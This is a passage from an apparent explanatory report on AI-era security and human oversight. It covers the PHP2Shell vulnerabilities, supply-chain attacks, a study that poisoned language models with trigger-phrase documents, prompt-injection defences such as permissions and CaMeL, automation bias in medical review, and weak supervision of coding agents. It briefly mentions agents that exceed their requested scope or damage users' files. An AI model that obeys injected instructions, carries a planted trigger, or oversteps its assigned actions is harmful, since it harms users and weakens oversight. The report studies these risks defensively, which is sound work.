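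### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Three months later, a much larger emergency began with PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Two flaws in it, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, could under the right conditions let someone without an account run their own code on a server. The flaws had existed for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

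In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which funds much of the work on the language, describes how the fix for one flaw was delayed. A developer saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024, while fixing a different problem that an outside audit had found. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, opening a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes to many add-ons written by other developers. The team worked by consensus and, fearing new errors, could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months while the flaw remained open. The Foundation calls this a "structural failure".

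AI-assisted research ended the stalemate. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a way to use the flaw to run code on a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, another security firm, and OpenAI later made further reports. Because two teams reported the same root cause on the same day, it is reasonable to assume that another team could find it and not report it.

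The fix still took 71 days. AI had also made the team's ordinary work harder by producing so many reports. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities but also had to examine over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated a known problem or described something nobody could reproduce. The Foundation uses AI to sort reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

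The release was planned for 22 October, but the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. According to the Foundation's account in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept spreading after the firm deleted it. The Foundation also says that early the next day, the software distributor Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance under embargo, published files that contained it. Attackers could then study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment on this allegation.

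The PHP project brought the release forward by a day. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), citing the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives the release time as 13:40 UTC on 21 October, less than 23 hours after the leak began.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches. That was about three days before the identifiers began to circulate, so the leak can't explain the attempt, and someone may have known about the flaws before it.

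Security agencies advised organisations to patch at once or disconnect (Kelly, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. MindLounge's *The bug AI found* (2026) lists government sites in Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland and the Czech Republic. Japanese banks also disconnected, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely (EconoTimes, *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research*, 2026).

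Many servers could not install the fix, so a faster release would not have helped them. The patches covered only version 8.2 and later, because the PHP project no longer maintains older ones. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old for updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

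### Few confirmed break-ins

By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to use the flaws. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked, and Germany's cybersecurity office found the flaws harder to exploit than expected.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October, decoy servers and sensors run by a laboratory in Delft had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful attacks on unpatched decoys. He had deliberately set these up to favour the attacker, so the results prove that the attack could work but not that it worked widely. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the claim. At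 that date there were no public reports of a confirmed break-in at a real organisation, although one could have gone unreported.

Whittaker writes that a wave of mass hacking was "largely averted". Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, disputes that the rush to patch was the reason. A huge number of neglected websites never got the patch, and they weren't hacked en masse either. They are a rough comparison group, and their survival suggests that the difficulty of the attack mattered more in that first week than the speed of the response.

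Hunt's argument covers only the days after the release. The number of attack requests was still rising on 26 October, and the security firm Trail of Bits reportedly had an unpublished attack that worked on normally configured servers. If criminals developed something similar, only patched sites would be safe, so the patch was worth installing even if it had prevented few break-ins so far. Taking a site offline is harder to judge, because the disruption is immediate and the benefit lasts only until the patch is in place. Six weeks later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. Nobody deciding whether to disconnect on 21 October could have known how hard the attack would be to carry out.

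The emergency patch was also incomplete. On 23 October the project warned of a related flaw that affected unusual configurations. It advised users to turn off one feature instead of issuing another emergency fix (The Hacker News, 2026). *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that on 19 November the project patched seven more critical flaws, one of which arose from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. An organisation that had installed only the October patch was still exposed.

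### When the update is the attack

Installing updates quickly protects against known flaws, but it means trusting whoever supplies them. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers had installed those updates, so keeping their software current had put them at risk.

A digital signature lets the customer confirm that a file came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It would stop an impostor, but it didn't stop the Orion attack, because the intruders had inserted their code before SolarWinds signed the update.

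A provenance check traces a file back to the source code and the process that built it. If an independent party rebuilds the program from the published source and gets a different file, something went wrong between the source and the released file. This could expose code added during building, as in the Orion case, but not malicious code that a trusted developer put in the source itself.

Staged installation, like the gradual rollout of a new model version, works well when harm appears quickly. The Orion code could stay inactive for up to two weeks, so a three-day trial would probably have found nothing. Staging also delays security fixes. A company that held every update for a week would still have had unpatched servers on 26 October, when attacks were already succeeding against Karimi's decoys. A sensible compromise is to stage emergency patches over hours and ordinary updates over days,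 and to switch off the affected feature in the meantime if possible.

Retraining gives attackers another way to tamper with an AI system, because anyone who can add to the training data may be able to influence the next version. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of several sizes on data that included malicious documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for every size tested, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A huge data set therefore gives less protection than one might expect. The behaviour was harmless and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to subtler behaviour or much larger models.

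Signing a data set shows that nobody has changed it since, not that its contents are true. Provenance records are more useful against poisoning because they let a developer exclude unknown sources, limit how much any one source contributes, and find every model trained on a source that later turns out to be bad. Regression tests are a weak check because a poisoned model can behave normally until an input contains its trigger, and a test set is unlikely to include that trigger by chance. Monthly retraining gives a hospital better bed forecasts, but it also gives an attacker twelve chances a year to poison the model.

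### Protections that work on a fooled model

Unlike training and filters, permissions don't depend on something recognising an attack. If an email assistant cannot send messages outside the company, a hidden instruction to forward the accounts to a stranger will fail, however convincing it is. The attacker has to find a flaw in the software that enforces the limit, which is a different task from fooling a model. Permissions are therefore much more independent of the other layers than a second filter would be.

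Data theft by prompt injection usually needs three things at once: the model reads material from strangers, it has access to private data, and it has a way to send data out. Removing any one of them blocks the theft. An assistant that reads strangers' emails can still be fairly safe if it works in a session without access to confidential files.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built a more flexible version of this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, plans from the user's request alone, before it reads anything from outside. Text in an email can then supply a detail, such as a date, but can't add a step to the plan. The system also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks whether it is allowed to go where the plan would send it. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended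 system. That is a real loss of usefulness, but the protection doesn't depend on how cleverly the hidden text is written. The guarantees don't stop a false statement in an email from producing a false summary.

Permissions limit the damage from each action, but repeated actions can still add up to a large loss. If a customer service agent may refund up to £50, an attacker who fools it 1,000 times takes £50,000. A daily limit of £500 across all refunds caps the loss whatever the model does, though it delays some honest customers on a busy day. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so it also needs patching.

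## Human review of individual AI decisions

A daily refund limit caps the losses if a model is fooled, but it applies to honest and fraudulent refunds alike. Organisations often have a person tell them apart by reviewing each output, with the power to overturn it before it takes effect. Whether this helps depends on how many of the system's errors the reviewer catches and how often they overturn correct outputs.

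### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the errors, leaving 20, but also wrongly overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, adding 38. The final total is 58 errors, eight more than without the review.

This reviewer catches most of the errors and leaves 96% of the correct outputs alone. But correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so wrongly overriding just 4% of them produces many mistakes.

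Let e be the AI's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f their false-override rate. Review corrects c × e of all cases and spoils f × (1 − e) of them, so it reduces errors only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e), which means c / f > (1 − e) / e

In the example, c / f is 15 but would have to exceed 19. As the AI improves, e shrinks and the right-hand side grows, so the reviewer has to meet a stricter standard. The table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the AI.

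| AI errors in 1,000 cases | Errors left after review | Errors added by review | Total | Highest false-override rate at which review still helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 32 | 112 | 15% |
| 100 | 40 | 36 | 76 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 20 | 38 | 58 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 44 | 0.6% |

The reviewer removes almost half of a poor system's errors but more than quadruples the errors of a good one. An organisation that upgrades its AI but keeps the same review procedure can therefore make a useful check harmful without noticing.

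With 50 AI errors, review is still worthwhile if a missed error is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a wrong override (38 divided by 30).

Reviewers can also change how much evidence they require before overruling the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, models monitoring with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same theory to checking AI-assisted work. In this theory, the reviewer sees some evidence that an output is wrong and overrules the output when that evidence passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the catch rate and the false-override rate.

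If all mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is again (1 − e) / e. With 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, the reviewer should overrule the AI only when what they see is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. In the simplest version of the theory, the reviewer in the example would then catch only 32% of the errors but wrongly overturn 0.7% of correct outputs. This would leave 40 errors instead of 58, without the reviewer becoming more skilled.

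With 10 errors in 1,000, the best threshold rises to 99. The reviewer would catch about one error and add about half of one, so the review would prevent only about half an error overall. A low override rate is therefore hard to interpret, because it could come from a sensible reviewer of a very accurate system or from one who approves everything without looking.

### When the advice is wrong

The calculation so far treats the reviewer's two rates as fixed, but seeing the AI's answer can change the reviewer's judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

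Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five people, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

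The study used no real AI, and nobody's care depended on the answers. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The radiologists also never rated the scans without a suggestion, so some of the fall may be because the scans were hard to rate.

A second experiment, which used a real AI, had much better results. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 patients, once with the AI's reading of the MRI scan and once without, at least two weeks apart. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI's help. Over the 8,000 readings, the AI led clinicians to correct 833 wrong diagnoses and to abandon 132 right ones. Those 132 changes made up 45.5% of the remaining errors. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had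 misled them.

The AI alone was right on about 91% of the same scans (calculated from the breakdown of the readings), so with the AI's help the clinicians did better than either the AI or they had done alone. The clinicians also had the patient's history and physical examination, while the AI read only the scan, which probably made their mistakes more independent of the AI's.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists fictional written breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, junior trainees chose the right next step 45.3% of the time, down from 77.3%. Senior trainees' accuracy hardly changed, at 89.3% and 90.7%.

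The table shows the results of all three experiments, converted into the two rates from the worked example. Its last column gives the AI error rate at which review breaks even, f / (c + f).

| Reviewers | AI errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Review helps if the AI's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 43% |
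| Mammograms, very experienced | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Written breast cases, junior trainees | 45% | 23% | 33% |
| Written breast cases, senior trainees | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Knee scans, all 40 clinicians | 67% | 0.7% | 1% |

The mammography figures look worse than they are, because a rating one step away from the reference counts as wrong even if the difference would hardly affect the patient. Still, no plausible correction would bring them near the knee figures. Results vary so widely that having a qualified person check every output is very little evidence of safety, so an organisation has to measure its own reviewers on its own task.

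Expertise in the task seems to protect people from being misled by AI errors, though unevenly. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked scans for aneurysms, which are weak spots in brain arteries. When the AI gave false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, the share was 63.3% with or without the false alarms.

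People may also be responding to advice in general and not to machines in particular, in which case replacing the AI with a confident colleague wouldn't solve the problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

### A diagnostic system that got steadily worse

A fault that develops after deployment is a harder test of human review, because people may already rely on the system. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students who classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

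The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the share of its recommendations that were correct then fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers also paired each audio recording with a picture of the heart sound from a different recording, as a further clue that something was broken.

Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. Making people answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves.

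Participants' final answers were 81.5% correct in the first block, below the 90% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. They did better than the AI in the second and third blocks, but their accuracy had fallen to 58.3% by the last block. In each of the last three blocks, they did worse than people working unaided, as measured by the initial answers of the group that judged first.

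Judging first did not help in this experiment. The two groups scored about the same overall. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52.1% right, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the AI first. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but with 24 people in each group, the gap may not recur.

In the group that judged first, unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI's performance declined, even on the mismatched recordings, so the mismatch alone can't easily explain the low final scores. People had often recorded the right answer and then changed it. Their confidence in their initial answers still fell, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves more readily than they doubted a system advertised as 96% accurate.

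After the experiment, only six people (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Counting disagreements between physicians and the AI can reveal a failure that isn't obvious from a single case. Suppose a physician working alone is right on three recordings in four. They would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings and seven or eight of the last ten. Software that compared their initial answers with the AI's would show the change quickly, especially if it pooled several physicians' answers. Having physicians judge before they see the AI's answer may therefore be more useful for monitoring the AI than for improving individual decisions.

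A fall from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings is faster and more extreme than most real faults, so the experiment can't show how reviewers would cope with a slow decline. But real faults do go unnoticed for long periods. Sánchez cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. A check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A clinician who sees one alert at a time can't work out either figure, and someone who only reviews alerts never sees the cases the model missed.

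### Helping people decide and catching the AI's errors

The case for human review often relies on trials that compare people using AI with people working alone. These trials measure whether AI helps people, not whether people make the AI safer. Measuring what the reviewer contributes requires a comparison with the AI working alone, which many trials leave out.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for combining human and AI judgement. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 past patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked alone and another worked with AMIE, a Google system based on a language model. Heart specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the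 unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

The cardiologists also reported that AMIE made up information that was probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one case, it described a heart abnormality that the scan report didn't mention, then withdrew the claim when a cardiologist challenged it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identify most fabrications, but they relied on the cardiologists' own reports. Nobody independently counted the fabrications the cardiologists missed, so the share they caught is unknown. The study is convincing evidence that AMIE helped cardiologists with these cases, but it doesn't measure how much safer the cardiologists made AMIE, because the specialists didn't compare the assisted assessments with AMIE's own.

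*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and marked suspicious areas.

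Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers surfaced between screening rounds in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out an increase of a fifth or more with AI. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Korea's AI-STREAM study also found more cancers with AI support (5.70 per 1,000 women, against 5.01 without it) in a programme where one radiologist reads each scan.

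Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of automation bias in which ten British screening readers saw 60 scans with and without AI. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers had included a large number of AI errors in the test. MASAI's totals included any harm of this kind, and the women screened with AI still did at least as well as those screened without it, so the benefits of AI can outweigh the harm from automation bias.

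The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested AI without radiologists, which MASAI did not. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. The margins of error overlap, so adding a radiologist to the AI increased the number of cancers detected modestly at most. These figures don't cover false alarms, which a radiologist might also have removed.

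*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's summary from those of doctors who didn't, which is evidence that doctors weren't copying the summaries wholesale. The result doesn't show whether they would have caught a bad summary.

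People can also fail to benefit from a system that outperforms them. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This is an imperfect test of human review, because the physicians wrote their own prompts and may never have seen the answers that scored 92%.

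### When the combination beats the better of the two

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone statistically combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes one example in which people alone were 55% accurate, people with the AI were 69% accurate, and the AI alone was 73% accurate.

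According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), combinations of people and AI usually outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining the two tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction, which gave some reason to hope that newer systems would do better.

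The follow-up study gives little support to that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. The study expresses each result as the difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual scores.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
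| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of +0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. This figure comes from 1,955 results in 420 papers. The negative figure is less certain, because only 171 results included the AI working alone and the experiments behind them varied enormously. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only samples of 30 at each stage. But two largely separate sets of experiments, on different kinds of AI, have now produced results in the same direction.

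An organisation can match the better of the two only if it knows in advance which one is better, as with the best single model in the voting studies.

The average result doesn't hold in every case. In the knee study, clinicians who weren't sports medicine specialists were 79.0% accurate alone, well below the AI, but 95.5% accurate with it. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with divided work may have differed from the others in other ways.

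### What the remedies achieve

Much of the advice on reducing automation bias is untested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of reviews, found that most of the reviews it covered offered remedies as recommendations or design principles without bringing together evidence that the remedies work.

Asking people to judge before seeing the AI's answer failed in the heart-sound experiment, but participants could replace their first answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one part of ScreenTrustCAD in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader and could send a scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading. The AI's result can't lead a radiologist to abandon a correct first reading if the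 radiologist hasn't seen it. An organisation that wants independent judgements probably has to keep the original ones and have someone else settle disagreements.

General training in AI has a weaker record. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. They could consult a chatbot, and for half of them the researchers had put serious errors into its advice on three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted it, and those who received flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so it may have helped somewhat. It was still not enough to protect them from the flawed advice. The knee clinicians had also seen examples of right and wrong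 AI diagnoses beforehand and been warned not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low, but it still misled them 132 times.

Training in the task itself looks more promising, because senior trainees and experienced aneurysm readers resisted wrong advice well. But those studies compared people who already differed in experience, and none tested whether training novices helped them catch more errors.

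Seeded test errors are wrong outputs that an organisation deliberately adds to a reviewer's work and removes before they affect anyone. Airport screeners face a similar test when their software inserts images of weapons into scanned bags. There seems to be little direct evidence that seeding makes reviewers of AI more alert, but it does make their catch rate easier to measure. Estimating a 60% catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 errors. At a natural error rate of 1%, an organisation would have to establish the right answer for some 9,200 cases to find that many, whereas with seeding it can insert the 92 errors itself.

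A test with only a few seeded errors can mislead. A reviewer who catches all three errors in a three-error test appears perfect, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a correction that would put their catch rate at 87.5%. The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. The test must measure how often reviewers override correct decisions as well, because otherwise they could score well by rejecting everything that looks slightly odd.

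A second reviewer can help a great deal or make things worse, depending on how the organisation combines the two reviewers' answers. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and wrongly overturn 4% of correct outputs, like the reviewer in the first example, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Errors left | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer | 20 | 38 | 58 |
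| Overturn if either reviewer objects | 8 | 74 | 82 |
| Overturn only if both object | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 18 | 4 | 22 |

Letting either reviewer overturn the AI produces the most errors, even though it sounds like the safest rule. A third reviewer would have to look at about 97 of the 1,000 cases and would cut errors by more than half compared with no review. Real reviewers will do worse, because some cases are hard for everyone. If they all see the same wrong suggestion before answering, they may all agree with it.

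An organisation can instead hide the AI's advice when it is likely to mislead. In the knee experiment, researchers estimated that withholding the 16 riskiest of 200 AI diagnoses would have reduced clinicians' errors from 290 to 265. The AI would have misled clinicians 77 times instead of 132, and would still have corrected them almost as often. But the researchers used the same data to choose which diagnoses to withhold and to calculate the benefit, which tends to exaggerate it. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that withholding doubtful advice helps when people are more accurate than the AI but is counterproductive when the AI is more accurate.

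The Mount Sinai bed-forecasting study left open whether nurses would do more good by reviewing only doubtful cases, but simple arithmetic suggests they might. If half of the 50 AI errors fall among the 100 cases in which the AI is least confident, a reviewer who checks only those cases catches 15 errors and adds 3. That leaves 38 errors in total, compared with 58 when every case is reviewed. Doubtful cases are probably hard for people too, but even if the reviewer caught only 40% of the errors in them and wrongly overturned 10% of the correct outputs, the total would be between 47 and 48, slightly below the 50 errors with no review. This approach works only if the AI's confidence is a fair guide to its errors, and it does not catch errors the AI makes with high confidence.

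### Reviewers who lose the skill to review

Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of errors over time because they get less practice doing the work themselves. The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after.

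That is a fall of about a fifth within months, among people who had been doing the job for years. But the study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could account for some of the fall. It also doesn't show whether the loss lasts. Nobody has shown the same effect in people who review AI outputs full time, though there is no obvious reason it wouldn't happen to them.

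The loss of skill matters most when the AI fails or goes offline and the reviewer has to take over. A clinic could keep its doctors in practice by scheduling some sessions without AI, which would also measure their unaided skill. But patients in those sessions would be worse off. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. At those rates, for roughly every seven patients examined without AI, one more would leave with an undetected adenoma.

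## Human oversight of fast, high-volume and autonomous systems

A radiologist can spend several minutes deciding whether an AI has misread a scan, but many systems act too often for people to give each action that much time. If a system takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes about 83 hours, which would require more than ten people working eight-hour shifts without a break. One person checking them all in a single shift would have less than three seconds per action.

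People often try to check everything even when they have little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

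### Approving, watching and auditing

A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the system and step in if necessary, or audit its actions afterwards. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls required approval a gate, because no action happens without it, and live monitoring a switch, because the system carries on unless someone intervenes.

Work that needs a person's approval stops when that person is absent, while work that a person only monitors continues unsupervised. This makes approval look safer, but it also means the approver holds up the work until they respond, which gives them a strong reason to click "yes" without reading.

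An audit cannot prevent the action it examines, but it may lead someone to reverse the action or correct the system before it repeats the mistake. Manheim and Homewood point out that preventing failures requires either real-time human judgment or limits defined in advance. For very fast actions, only limits are possible. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which nobody can veto in time, though someone can set its sensitivity beforehand. The daily refund cap in the customer service example is the same kind of limit.

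### How people supervise coding agents

The best usage data come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions of Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, such as running a command, unless they changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 did so in over 40%.

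Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Experience may not explain the whole difference, because only keen users reach 750 sessions, and they may have been bolder from the start.

When businesses used Anthropic's models through its API, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise complex work less closely even though it is harder to follow.

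Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off altogether.

There are fewer independent data, but they show similar results. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

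*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped much. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

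### Neglect or better-placed attention

A 97% approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove neglect, because most requests may be harmless. Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits that account.

However, people mostly interrupt to get the work right, not to prevent harm. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The developers Wu and colleagues studied also interrupted when an agent misunderstood the task, chose a poor approach or changed more than they had asked. Someone who corrects an agent's code carefully can still approve a command that deletes a database.

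Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, as did developers who knew of security or privacy incidents. These findings count against the more hopeful interpretation that people who grant more autonomy are saving their attention for the risky requests, since such people should read the remaining requests more carefully. But the findings are correlations in a survey of volunteers, so they don't show that autonomy causes carelessness.

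Experiments test attention more directly. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so working developers may well do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but the testers who clicked through fastest may also have seen the most requests.

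Asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee that they will read each request more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action let through about 40% of the excessive ones.

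Another group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They received about 11 requests instead of 18 but let through about 60% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users had explicitly approved 133.

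The evidence suggests that people who stop approving every action keep watching the quality of the work, but there is little sign that they watch more closely for dangerous actions.

### What a clean record proves

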